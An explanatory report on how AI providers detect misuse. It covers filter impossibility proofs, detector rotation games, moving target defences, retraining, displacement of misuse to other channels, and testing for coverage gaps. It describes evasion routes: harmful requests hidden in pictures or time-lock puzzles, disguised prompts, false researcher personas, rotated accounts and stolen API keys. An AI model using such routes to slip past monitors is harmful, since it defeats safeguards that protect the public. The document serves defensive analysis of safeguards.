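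This generalizes the earlier argument about identical reads, and the remedy is similar because the request may reveal which rewriting the user asked for. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't apply to checks that combine inputs and outputs, such as exchange classifiers. They didn't consider methods that read a model's internal state.

Their other arguments do apply to exchange classifiers. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can decide from a program's description whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, so no detector can correctly judge every program a model might write. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but antivirus companies have found the problem hard in practice too. Exchange classifiers can also miss a harmful task split across several conversations.

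These results rule out a perfect guarantee, but they are consistent with a useful detector, such as a classifier that catches 95% of actual attempts. Models also make mistakes when they rewrite their answers, as the GPQA scores showed, although Glukhov and colleagues point out that tools for running code could remove many of these errors. They recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as monitoring accounts and limiting what untrusted users can access.

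In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show how to make harmful prompts that any filter weaker than the model it protects cannot distinguish from innocent ones. Their proof hides the harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing to solve, in steps that cannot be run in parallel. A powerful model has time to solve the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster does not.

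The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to its internals. It also concerns a model built specifically to open the puzzles. It therefore proves that this kind of filter can't protect some models, but doesn't show that Claude or GPT is among them. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but note that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once seemed artificial. In 2016, one such weakness in programs on the Ethereum network led to the theft of over $60 million.

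The theorem can still apply to a cascade with a powerful second classifier, because that classifier never receives a harmful request that the low-compute classifier in front can't detect. An activation probe also takes little compute, but it reads the model's internal state, and the theorem covers only filters outside the model. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a reliable probe, though it doesn't show that anyone can build one.

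Ball and colleagues also prove that output filters can fail even when the filter has more computing power than the model and sees both the request and the answer. They construct a model and a definition of harm for which recognising a harmful answer requires solving a puzzle beyond any practical filter. They acknowledge that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise, so their result has little bearing on instructions for a well-known poison. It is more relevant to something like a business plan whose harmful effects would be hard for anyone to foresee.

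They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that judgement has to be part of the model itself. The proofs support this only as a claim about guarantees for every possible model. External filters can still be useful on existing models, where Cunningham and colleagues found that they made universal jailbreaks slow and difficult to find.

### The price of reading more

Stronger safeguards can block more legitimate work. In SecureBio's tests, Astra wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1% for Sol. These rates are much higher than the rate at which Anthropic's classifiers flagged ordinary traffic, partly because SecureBio's requests come from a specialised test.

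People who defend computer systems may notice these restrictions more than most, because they sometimes build a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's evaluation, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% for vetted users in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards to get in users' way more at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that its monitors might also interrupt long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

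Checks on different channels add to one another. If an exchange passes through five detectors, each with an independent false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one wrongly flags it is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

That is five times the rate of one detector. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce the false alarms, but it would again let through any harm that only one of them can recognise. Liu and colleagues found this with plain buttons, where the guard caught none of the harmful clicks when both comparisons had to flag a click before it would block it.

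Broader inspection also exposes more private material. A click guard receives whatever is on the screen, which might include a medical letter in another window. To link conversations, the provider must keep some record of them. OpenAI says that its monitoring of Astra respects its agreements not to retain certain customers' data, and that as a result it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation.

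A check adds delay only if the system waits for it. Astra's activation classifiers hold up an answer only when they find something suspicious, so most users wait no longer than before. The monitor that runs alongside Astra's actions also avoids routine delays, but it may act too late to stop a harmful action. That risk is acceptable when an agent is drafting a report, because someone can delete a bad draft, but a bank transfer needs a check that finishes before the money leaves.

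## Does rotating between detectors help?

Rotating between detectors, on a schedule or at random, helps against channel substitution only if the detectors inspect different channels. Even then, it catches less misuse than running all of them on every exchange.

If the classified-ads website picked one of three text filters at random, a photograph of a ticket advertisement would get past any of them. Rotating between WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 would likewise have stopped none of the 100 harmful requests in pictures.

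An operator who flipped a coin before each request to choose between WildGuard and GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts pictures, would have stopped about half of them. Running GuardReasoner-VL every time would have stopped 99. Rotating between detectors that inspect different channels is therefore worth considering only when the operator can't cover every channel all the time.

Retraining is a different defence, in which the same detector stays in use and its makers update it with examples of new attacks. In the earlier notation, retraining changes the rule *f* but not the read *r*.

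### A game with two channels

Suppose every exchange with an AI system contains both text and a picture, and harmful content could be in either. A text detector catches 90% of misuse in text and an image detector catches 80% of misuse in pictures, but neither catches anything in the other channel. The operator can run only one of them on each exchange. The attacker knows all this and finds both channels equally useful, but has to choose one without knowing which detector will run.

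If the operator always runs the text detector, or always runs the image detector, it catches nobody who switches to the other medium. If it instead chooses at random, running the text detector with probability *p*, the chance of catching an attempt is 0.9*p* in text and 0.8(1 − *p*) in pictures.

| Detector in force | Caught in text | Caught in pictures | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always text | 90% | 0% | 0% |
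| Text 70% of the time, otherwise image | 63% | 24% | 24% |
| Text 50% of the time, otherwise image | 45% | 40% | 40% |
| Text 47% of the time, otherwise image | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Always image | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Both, every time | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Raising *p* improves detection in text and worsens it in pictures, so the lowest rate is highest when the two are equal:

0.9*p* = 0.8(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.8 / 1.7 ≈ 47%

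The better detector runs slightly less often because it needs fewer runs to give the same protection. With this mix, the operator catches 42% of attempts whichever channel the attacker uses. Knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker, but knowing which detector is running would, because they could then always use the channel it doesn't read. A fresh random draw for each exchange is therefore safer than a timetable that changes the detector once a day.

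Running both detectors catches at least 80%, almost twice as much as rotating between them, so rotation is worthwhile only when running both is too expensive. An operator who could run both on half of all exchanges and one on the rest could raise the lowest catch rate to about 64%.

Rotation gets worse as the number of channels grows. If each channel has its own detector with catch rate *d*ᵢ and only one can run, the best guaranteed catch rate *v* satisfies

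1/*v* = 1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂ + … + 1/*d*ₙ

With five channels and detectors that each catch 90%, the guaranteed detection rate *v* is only 18%. If any channel has no detector, *v* is zero however the operator rotates the others.

The best mix also depends on how useful each channel is to the attacker. Suppose 60% of undetected attempts succeed in text but only 30% in pictures. The operator should then equalise the attacker's success rates instead of the catch rates, which means running the text detector about 69% of the time. Attackers would succeed in 23% of attempts through either channel. If the operator kept the 47% mix, attackers could use text and succeed in 35% of attempts.

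In many systems, the operator wouldn't need to rotate between detectors. A text-only exchange can go to the text detector, and the image detector can run only when there is a picture. A cascade can also run an expensive detector only on suspicious exchanges. Rotation makes more sense for checks that are too expensive to run widely, such as human review of stored conversations. Reviewers who can read only a small sample shouldn't take all of it from the same channel.

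### Repeated attempts

A 42% chance of detection is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. Each attempt gets past the best mix with probability 57.6%. If a block has no further consequences and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.424⁵ ≈ 98.6%

Running both detectors would lower this to about 67% for an attacker who uses pictures. That is a real improvement, but it is still a poor result if one harmful answer could do serious damage.

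Suppose instead that the operator closes the account at the first detection. The expected number of successes before closure is then

0.576 / 0.424 ≈ 1.36

An attacker who uses pictures could expect only 0.25 successes with both detectors running, but would never lose the account if only the text detector were running.

Whether 1.36 successes is acceptable depends on what the attacker needs. Anthropic expected an untrained weapon-maker to need dozens of answers, and the chance of getting ten in a row past the best mix is about 0.4%. But someone who needs only one answer has a 58% chance of getting it on the first try. Opening more accounts also helps the attacker. Ten accounts would give an expected 13.6 successes unless the operator could link them.

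Closing accounts after a single detection would also penalize innocent users. If the checks together wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests and errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. An operator might wait for three detections, but an attacker could then expect about 4.1 successes before losing the account.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A text detector that misses a particular disguise once will probably miss it again, and the image detector doesn't inspect text at all. An attacker who finds such a disguise could use it repeatedly and succeed far more than 1.36 times.

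### When a random mix beats a fixed classifier

The two-channel game is easy to solve because each side has only two choices. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) study a defender who can use any classifier and an attacker who can choose among many attacks. An attack *v* brings the attacker a reward *R*(*v*), minus a fixed penalty *c* if the classifier detects it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a penalty for false alarms.

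In most cases of interest, the defender has to randomise. If they always use the same rule, the attacker can pick the best attack that it allows, and the defender then has a reason to change the rule. This stops only at an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. All the attacks that the attacker uses must then pay equally well, so for two such attacks with detection probabilities π₁ and π₂,

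*R*₁ − *c*π₁ = *R*₂ − *c*π₂

If one attack is worth 3 units to an attacker, another is worth 2, and getting caught subtracts 5, the defender has to catch the more valuable attack 20 percentage points more often to make the two equally attractive.

Dritsoula and colleagues also prove that the defender loses nothing by choosing at random from only the rules that flag every attack worth more than some threshold. With 20 possible attacks, this reduces the number of rules to consider from over a million to 21.

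Their model assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. They point out that this is reasonable for a malicious phone app that makes money before the store removes it, but not for a spam filter that blocks a message before anyone reads it. A live output classifier is more like the spam filter. Offline monitoring fits the model better because the user already has the answer. The model also assumes that each side moves once, at the same time, and knows exactly what the other stands to gain, but an AI provider rarely knows what a misuser would gain from an answer.

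More importantly for channel substitution, every classifier in the model receives the same features. The model treats measuring additional features as a separate investment, and the researchers examine when a new sensor would be worth buying.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion about image classifiers in *Randomization matters*. Their attacker can make small changes to a picture that a person wouldn't notice, and incurs at least a small penalty for doing so. They prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mix of two classifiers does better against the worst attack.

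Building the mix involves finding the best attack on the original classifier, then choosing a second classifier that handles the attacked pictures well. An attack designed for one classifier should then fail when the other is running. Adding a classifier also creates new weaknesses, but an attacker can exploit each only part of the time. The improvement therefore depends on choosing the right probability of running each classifier.

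Pinot and colleagues tested a mix of two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The mix used one classifier 80% of the time and the other 20%. Under attack, it classified 55% of the pictures correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist attacks. On unaltered pictures, its accuracy was 80%, slightly below the single classifier's 83%. The attack was designed for the mix and took account of both classifiers and the exact probability of using each. However, these are the researchers' own tests, and they acknowledge that their method does not guarantee any level of accuracy.

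Their proof doesn't let the attacker randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both sides randomise and illustrates the result with points on a line. Half the points belong to one class and lie at 0. The other half belong to a second class and are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1.

One simple classifier assigns only the points on the far left to the second class, and another assigns only those on the far right. Without an attack, each is wrong a quarter of the time. Under attack, each is always wrong, because the attacker can move every point the classifier would have classified correctly to the wrong side. If the defender chooses between them by flipping a coin, the attacker has to guess which way to move the points at 0 and is right only half the time, so the error rate falls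 from 100% to 75%.

If the attacker always moved those points to the right, the defender could switch permanently to the left-hand classifier and reduce the error rate to 50%. So the attacker has to flip a coin too. Once both sides do this, neither can improve by changing only its own strategy. Meunier and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, such games have a pair of random strategies that comes as close as desired to this balance. They also show that randomising does not help when nobody is attacking.

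In both studies of image classifiers, the attacker can change an input only within a set limit, and every classifier receives the changed input. The proofs therefore support mixing classifiers with different weaknesses, but they don't cover an attacker who moves a request to another channel.

### Tests of moving target defences

A moving target defence keeps changing a computer system's configuration to frustrate attackers. For example, a network might keep changing its computers' addresses so that an attacker's map of it goes out of date. In *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019) trace the idea to work on fault-tolerant computers in the 1970s. They compare it to a shell game, in which the operator moves the cups until players lose track of the pea.

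Cho and colleagues stress that a change has to alter the attack surface, meaning the parts of the system an attacker can act on. Replacing one text detector with another doesn't do this for someone already using pictures.

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea to image classifiers of the kind used in cars. If every car of a model has the same classifier, an attacker can study one car and design a sticker that makes all of them misread a road sign. Song, Yan and Tan therefore had each system train new classifiers of its own after leaving the factory.

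Images designed to fool the original classifier still fooled a new one 7% to 17% of the time. Song and colleagues therefore ran several new classifiers on each image and treated disagreement between them as a sign of attack. They considered choosing at random among a few known models a weaker defence, because an attacker might find one image that fools them all. The 7% to 17% range comes from attacks that targeted only the original classifier, so it doesn't show how often an attacker who adapted to the new ones could succeed.

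Rashid and Such (2023) ran a harder test in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, evaluating four moving target defences on three collections of malicious and harmless software. The attackers didn't know that the defence could change, but they used its verdicts to adapt. In one type of attack they practised on substitute models first, and in the other they adjusted each sample in response to the detector's answers.

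The table shows the share of altered samples that got past the detector. The percentages for the first type of attack cover only samples that had already fooled the substitute models. The query results also include some fixed defences for comparison.

| Collection | Substitute models: average | Substitute models: peak | Repeated queries: average | Repeated queries: peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 56% | 96.3% | 72% | 99% |
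| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 12.9% | 42.3% | 69% | 91% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 50.3% | 96.1% | 90.3% | 100% |

The attackers had less success with the Windows collection partly because they could only add features to Windows programs, while they could also remove features from Android programs. Most defences failed within 100 to 150 queries.

Two of the four defences rarely or never changed models in practice. One always chose the same model from its set, and the other created new models only when it was idle. Rashid and Such took samples that had already evaded the defences and submitted each one 100 times. Three of the four defences let them through every time. Only StratDef, which switches between more varied models, gave less consistent results. In the attack with substitute models, samples that had evaded StratDef once did so again 95%, 53% and 65% of the time on average, depending on the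 dataset.

StratDef was also harder to fool in the first place. When the attacker had no inside information, the query attack succeeded against it only about 20% of the time on DREBIN. But better-informed attackers could evade it much more often. Another defence, Morphence, replaced its models after a certain number of queries, but an outsider could estimate that number.

One of the strongest defences ran every model instead of rotating between them, and flagged a program if any model flagged it. This made it hard to evade, but gave it a much higher false positive rate than most of the other defences. The tradeoff is similar in the two-channel game, where running both detectors catches more misuse but also adds their false alarms together.

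Rashid and Such recommend using more varied models, changing them at random instead of in response to users' queries, and adding a way to detect attacks in progress. They tested altered lists of program features, with rules meant to preserve what each program did, but didn't build and run the altered malware, so attackers might do somewhat worse in practice. All the models in a defence also received the same list of features, so the experiment tests obfuscation and doesn't show what happens when an attacker changes channels.

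Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) reported much better results in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, an early study of language models. Their system collects answers from several models, filters out harmful or unhelpful ones and chooses at random among the rest. They reported that the attack success rate fell from 37.5% to 0%, while refusals fell from as much as 50% to 0%.

The drop to zero doesn't show how much the random choice contributed, because the system also filtered the answers. A fixed system with the same filter might have done just as well. The models date from 2023, and all worked with text. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024), a later project involving two of the same researchers, develops a moving target defence for models that an operator can use but not modify.

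Each of these experiments gave all its models the same kind of input, so none measures rotation between a text detector and an image detector. A direct test would let attackers choose the channel and tell them the odds of each detector running. It would compare a fixed text detector, the best random mix, and running both detectors at once. The two-channel game predicts how these would rank, but the 42% figure depends on made-up catch rates.

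### Retraining after new attacks

Retraining is more useful against new kinds of obfuscation. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) first tested a version of Llama Guard on 100 harmful prompts. It blocked 72% of them in plain language but only 50%, 20% and 12% when they were disguised in three different ways.

Yang and colleagues built a small classifier that looks for prompts unlike those in its original training data. When it finds one, it uses the prompt to update only a small part of the model. To test this, they introduced ten known types of attack one at a time, as though attackers had just invented them. For each type, they used about half of the prompts for updates and kept 50 for testing.

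The classifier reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard given the same kind of training. The slowest type of attack took 38 updates. In a separate test, a single classifier learned all ten types in sequence and blocked every test prompt of each type after training on that type.

Retraining can also make a detector worse at its original job. The detector scored 80% on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts when the researchers updated the whole model, compared with 85% when they updated only a small part. The score accounts for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms.

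The speed of retraining matters when attackers keep changing their methods. Suppose a detector normally catches 90% of attempts, but every 30 days all attackers adopt a new disguise, and the detector catches only 12% until it is retrained. Average detection is 64% if retraining takes ten days and about 85% if it takes two.

The attacks in the *AdaptiveGuard* experiment didn't respond to the updates, but a real attacker could switch to a new disguise as soon as the old one stopped working. Pinot and colleagues show that, in their setting, once a classifier has learned to resist the best attack, a different attack always becomes the best one. Retraining can still be worthwhile, since finding the next attack may take much more work, but the developer can't expect any update to be the last.

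The choice of prompts also favoured the system. For both training and the final tests, Yang and colleagues used only attacks that their system had already flagged as unusual. An attack disguised as an ordinary prompt would not have triggered an update. In live traffic, most unusual prompts would probably be innocent, because misuse is rare, so someone would have to check them before the system was trained to treat them as harmful.

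Like any other training, these updates can't close a coverage gap. Even if an offline monitor found a harmful picture and labelled the exchange as misuse, a text detector could learn only to block the caption, including when other people used it with harmless pictures. The operator should instead use such examples to train a detector that reads pictures.

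## Does closing one channel reduce misuse or move it?

Closing a channel usually reduces misuse, but by less than the number of blocked attempts, because some people find another route. Misuse that moves in this way is called displacement.

### Moving or giving up

Suppose 1,000 people misuse an AI system through text, and all of them succeed until the operator adds a filter. The filter stops 900. Of those, 30% try another channel, and 60% of the people who try it succeed. The number of successes is then

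100 + 900 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 262

Misuse falls by 74%, not by the 90% that the filter's block count implies. Another 630 people give up, and 108 move but fail.

More generally, let *d* be the share of attempts that the filter stops, *m* the share of stopped people who move, and *q* the share of movers who succeed. Misuse then falls by

*d*(1 − *mq*)

In the example, *mq* is 18%, so the filter keeps 82% of its benefit. If the operator adds a detector that catches 90% of attempts in the second channel, *q* drops from 60% to 6% and the total falls to about 116 successes, unless the people it catches move to yet another channel.

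The formula treats every success as equally harmful. If a success in the new channel did more than about 5.6 times as much damage as one in text, the filter would increase total harm.

Whether someone moves depends on what the remaining routes offer. A simple way to model the choice is to give each route a payoff of

*pV* − *c* − *rL*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of the result, *c* the cost of trying, *r* the chance of getting caught and *L* the loss that follows. A rational actor takes the route with the highest payoff and gives up if every payoff is negative.

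A hypothetical ticket seller on the classified-ads website can no longer get typed advertisements through. A photographed advertisement takes $5 worth of effort and has a 60% chance of producing a sale, but also a 20% chance that another user reports it and the seller loses an account worth $50. The expected payoff for a $100 ticket is 60 − 5 − 10 = $45, so the seller switches to photographs, but for a $20 ticket it is 12 − 5 − 10 = −$3, so the seller gives up.

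*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), a review of economic research, similarly describes defensive measures as ways to make attacks harder or less likely to succeed. It also mentions policies that make nonviolent acts easier. An AI provider does something loosely comparable when it offers researchers vetted access, which gives them less reason to look for ways around the classifiers.

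### Metal detectors and other attacks

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. The economist Walter Enders thought some attackers would turn to other types of attack. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, he says he expects terrorist groups to economise on scarce resources much as businesses do, so a group will switch to a similar type of attack when one type requires more resources.

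Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this with quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the level of each type of attack from the past levels of every type, so it can detect links between them. They combined it with intervention analysis, which estimates how a series changes after a policy begins, to examine six policies.

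*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnappings. Some kinds of attack therefore replaced hijackings, while another declined along with them.

The detectors were still useful. In an earlier study, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) judged them the most successful of four antiterrorism policies. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to what works against crime, rates airport screening "Promising", but only for its effect on hijackings.

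Public Safety Canada is more cautious in its summary of a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. The department accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings but says only that there "may" be displacement to other attacks.

The caution is reasonable. American airports installed the detectors at about the same time, so researchers mostly have to compare the years before with the years after, and other events could have changed both hijackings and kidnappings.

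The number of attacks can also be a poor measure of harm. In a US National Science Foundation article, Sandler concludes that when terrorists attacked people instead of facilities, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

### Chip cards and online fraud

Channel substitution means doing the same task through a different channel. Card fraud is a closer comparison than a terrorist's switch from hijacking a plane to kidnapping someone, which changes the task. The chip in a payment card makes the card hard to counterfeit, but it protects only purchases at a terminal that reads it. A criminal can still type a stolen card number into a website.

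*Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) compares 2015 with 2016 using a Federal Reserve survey of card networks. Chip payments grew from 3.2% to 26.4% of legitimate in-person card spending between those years.

| Type of payment | Fraud, 2015 | Fraud, 2016 | Fraud per $10,000 spent, 2015 | Fraud per $10,000 spent, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | $12.17 | $9.34 |
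| Remote | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | $15.45 | $18.71 |
| All card payments | $7.07 billion | $7.48 billion | $13.55 | $13.46 |

In-person fraud fell by about a fifth and remote fraud rose by about a third, leaving the overall fraud rate almost unchanged. Part of the remote increase came from people spending more online. We can roughly correct for this by applying the 2015 fraud rates to 2016 spending, which gives about $0.88 billion more in-person fraud than actually occurred and about $0.80 billion less remote fraud. If all the extra remote fraud came from criminals who had switched from in-person fraud, displacement offset about 90% of the reduction in in-person fraud.

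The true share could be quite different, because both rates had already risen between 2012 and 2015, before chips were common. If both would have kept rising without chips, then chips prevented more in-person fraud than this estimate suggests and caused less of the remote fraud. Gerdes and colleagues also point to a growing supply of online fraud techniques, and warn against inferring much from two years. According to American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong*, merchants and card networks disagreed about whether chips had pushed fraud online, and the networks, which had promoted the chips, said the chips had not.

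The in-person success also looks less clear in later figures. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, tracked debit card fraud through 2021. On networks that traditionally checked a signature, such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud fell from $9.00 per $10,000 spent in person in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, but was back up to $9.10 by 2021. On networks that traditionally asked for a PIN, counterfeit fraud rose at first and then fell to $1.70, about half its 2015 level.

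Hayashi suggests that card skimming, in which criminals copy data from a card reader, may partly explain the rebound. When a terminal can't read a chip, it may still fall back on the older magnetic stripe, which is much easier to copy.

Fraud with lost or stolen cards also nearly tripled on the signature networks, from $1.60 to $4.50 per $10,000. A chip can show that a card is genuine, but not that the person holding it is the owner, and these networks stopped requiring signatures in 2018. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was only about $0.10 per $10,000 in 2021, so chip cards can limit counterfeiting more than they have in the United States.

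### When crime doesn't move

Displacement is less common in ordinary crime than these two cases might suggest. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. The evaluations included 574 observations that could show whether crime had moved. Displacement appeared in 26% of them, and the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond the protected target, in 27%.

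The 26% is the share of observations in which displacement occurred, not the share of crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes crime research for police, reports that when displacement does occur, it tends to be smaller than the gain. In the earlier formula, *mq* is usually well below 1.

These counts are fairly rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or a spreading benefit, which is weaker than proving that either occurred. The evaluations were drawn from a collection of more than 200, and the rest gave no usable evidence on the question. Evaluators can also miss crime that moves somewhere they aren't measuring.

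On a public housing estate in Kirkholt, extra protection for some houses reduced burglary across the whole estate. Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* attributes such spreading benefits partly to offenders' uncertainty about how far the added risk extends. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests that burglars may know about a new measure but not its exact scope, and so avoid more targets than they need to.

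Similarly, an AI user whose typed request is blocked might assume that the system checks pictures just as carefully. Suppose 200 other people were already misusing the system through pictures, and 120 of them succeeded. If a fifth of the 200 stopped because they wrongly believed the new text filter covered pictures, there would be 24 fewer successes, offsetting a small part of the 162 that moved in.

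But this uncertainty probably protects AI systems less than it protects houses. A burglar who misjudges a target risks arrest, while an AI user who tries another channel often risks only losing an account. Switching channels may also take very little time. An adaptive attacker is therefore more likely than a burglar to discover the limits of a defence.

### What blocked AI users have done

AI companies' threat reports describe several ways people carried on after a refusal. Some stayed in the same channel and changed the request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic who asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. After Claude refused, the user switched to claims from anonymous sources, but didn't get the most dangerous thing they had asked for.

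Google similarly reports that some people posed as security researchers or as students in hacking competitions to get information that its Gemini model would otherwise withhold. This tactic is closer to obfuscation than to channel substitution, because a text detector still receives the request. Google used what it learned to strengthen the model and its classifiers.

Other people changed accounts. Anthropic found influence operations that rotated accounts and hid their location. It also describes a hacker who attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. A hacker may also choose stolen keys because the victim pays for the computing and the traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer, so their use doesn't prove that a block drove the hacker to them.

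Misuse can also move away from the provider altogether. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

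The user's reports on wider operations mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, models that the operators ran on their own computers. Those mentions don't prove that either model planned the campaign against Takaichi, and people could have done the work themselves. The campaign had little visible effect, and its YouTube videos got single-digit views, but OpenAI can't tell how much better it would have done with ChatGPT's help.

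People also combine models without being blocked first. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. Moving from text to video was a step in the operation's work and not necessarily a response to a defence.

The remedy depends on where the user moves. If a user switches from text to pictures within one system, the operator can add a detector for pictures. If the user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware, the original provider can't inspect the output at all. The provider's figures improve either way, but the public benefits only if the user gives up or gets worse help elsewhere. A weaker model might give worse help, just as some evasion techniques make a model's answers less accurate.

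### Why channel changes are hard to observe

None of these cases shows someone who was blocked in text moving the same task to a picture, file or tool call within the same system. This is only weak evidence that such moves are rare, because the provider would miss them if its classifiers don't inspect those channels.

In the example with 1,000 people, the text filter records 900 blocks. If no detector reads the second channel, the 270 people who move there look the same in the records as the 630 who give up. The operator would conclude that misuse fell by 90%, when it fell by 74%. The example's 30% and 60% are invented, and the threat reports don't provide real values for them.

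Larger collections of cases have the same limitation. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and investigations, and chose them because they had enough detail for a thorough assessment, so they are not a random sample of misuse. They can show what detected attackers do, but someone who successfully used an uninspected channel would be less likely to appear among them.

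*Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid its monitoring. The attackers Anthropic still sees may therefore be less skilled than those who leave.

Some evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside partners and public sources among the ways the company learns of misuse, and a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group led Anthropic to the propagandist in the Central African Republic. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on data from Gemini and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Investigators who start from a victim or a suspect can examine everything in an account, including channels no detector reads.

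Such investigations probably reach only a small fraction of cases. If they uncovered 5% of the 162 successes in the second channel, the operator would learn of about eight. It would also have to connect each one to an earlier blocked request, which is difficult if the user has changed accounts. OpenAI learned that the campaign against Takaichi had continued because the same user returned to ChatGPT for help with the report.

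## How can tests reveal a channel that no detector inspects?

An operator can find a coverage gap by sending the same harmful and harmless material through every channel and counting what each detector blocks. Counting the system's total refusals isn't enough to find the gap, because the model refuses many harmful requests by itself, which can make a detector look effective even if it never received them.

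### Who refused?

When a classifier blocks a model's answer, it replaces the answer with a fixed message, so software can count blocks by searching the stored responses for exact copies of that message. Zhang and colleagues did this, then used a language model to identify refusals among the remaining responses. They warn that searching for similar wording would count some of the model's own refusals as blocks. Researchers who kept their responses could apply the same method to old experiments without rerunning them.

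The classifier's share of the refusals is then

blocks / (blocks + model's refusals)

Zhang and colleagues calculated this share for WildGuard, a text-only classifier, in front of two models. The result depended on what WildGuard received.

| What WildGuard received | Blocks per 100 requests | Model's own refusals | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in a picture | 0 | 36 or 91 | 0% |
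| The disguised text that an attacker would send | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can choose whether to send a picture or disguised text, but only a tester can give WildGuard the plain request behind a disguise, so the 99% figure could never occur in real use. A results table that listed only the defence, the model and the overall success rate would not show this difference between the three rows.

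The total is most misleading when the model is cautious. In a test of InternVL3 with 100 harmful requests in pictures, the system refused all 100 with GuardReasoner-VL in front of the model and 91 with a text-only classifier. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of the requests itself, but the text-only classifier blocked none, so all 91 refusals came from the model. An operator who saw only the totals might reasonably choose the text-only classifier, especially if it cost less to run. With the less cautious Pixtral behind WildGuard, the total fell to 36, which would have made the gap much easier to notice.

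A high block rate doesn't prove that a classifier prevents much harm. Without a classifier, InternVL3 gave harmful answers to only 8 of the 100 pictures, so GuardReasoner-VL's 99 blocks prevented at most 8 harmful answers. With Pixtral, almost the same number of blocks prevented 58 harmful answers. An operator therefore needs to test the model without any detectors as well as count the blocks.

Zhang and colleagues thought of this analysis after collecting the data, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for a pattern. They then registered their predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations of model, classifier and input, and the predictions held. When they collected the disguised requests again, WildGuard still blocked 28 to 30 out of 100.

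### Tests that give the defence too much

A benchmark usually stores each harmful request in plain words, and the test software disguises it before sending it to the model. If the software gives the defence the plain version by mistake, the defence will appear to have recognised the disguise. Zhang and colleagues call this exaggeration of the defence's performance "grant inflation", because the test grants the defence information it wouldn't have in real use.

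WildGuard reduced harmful answers by 9 to 20 percentage points when given the disguised requests, and by 38 to 59 points when given the plain ones. It helped somewhat, but the faulty test made it look roughly three to six times as effective.

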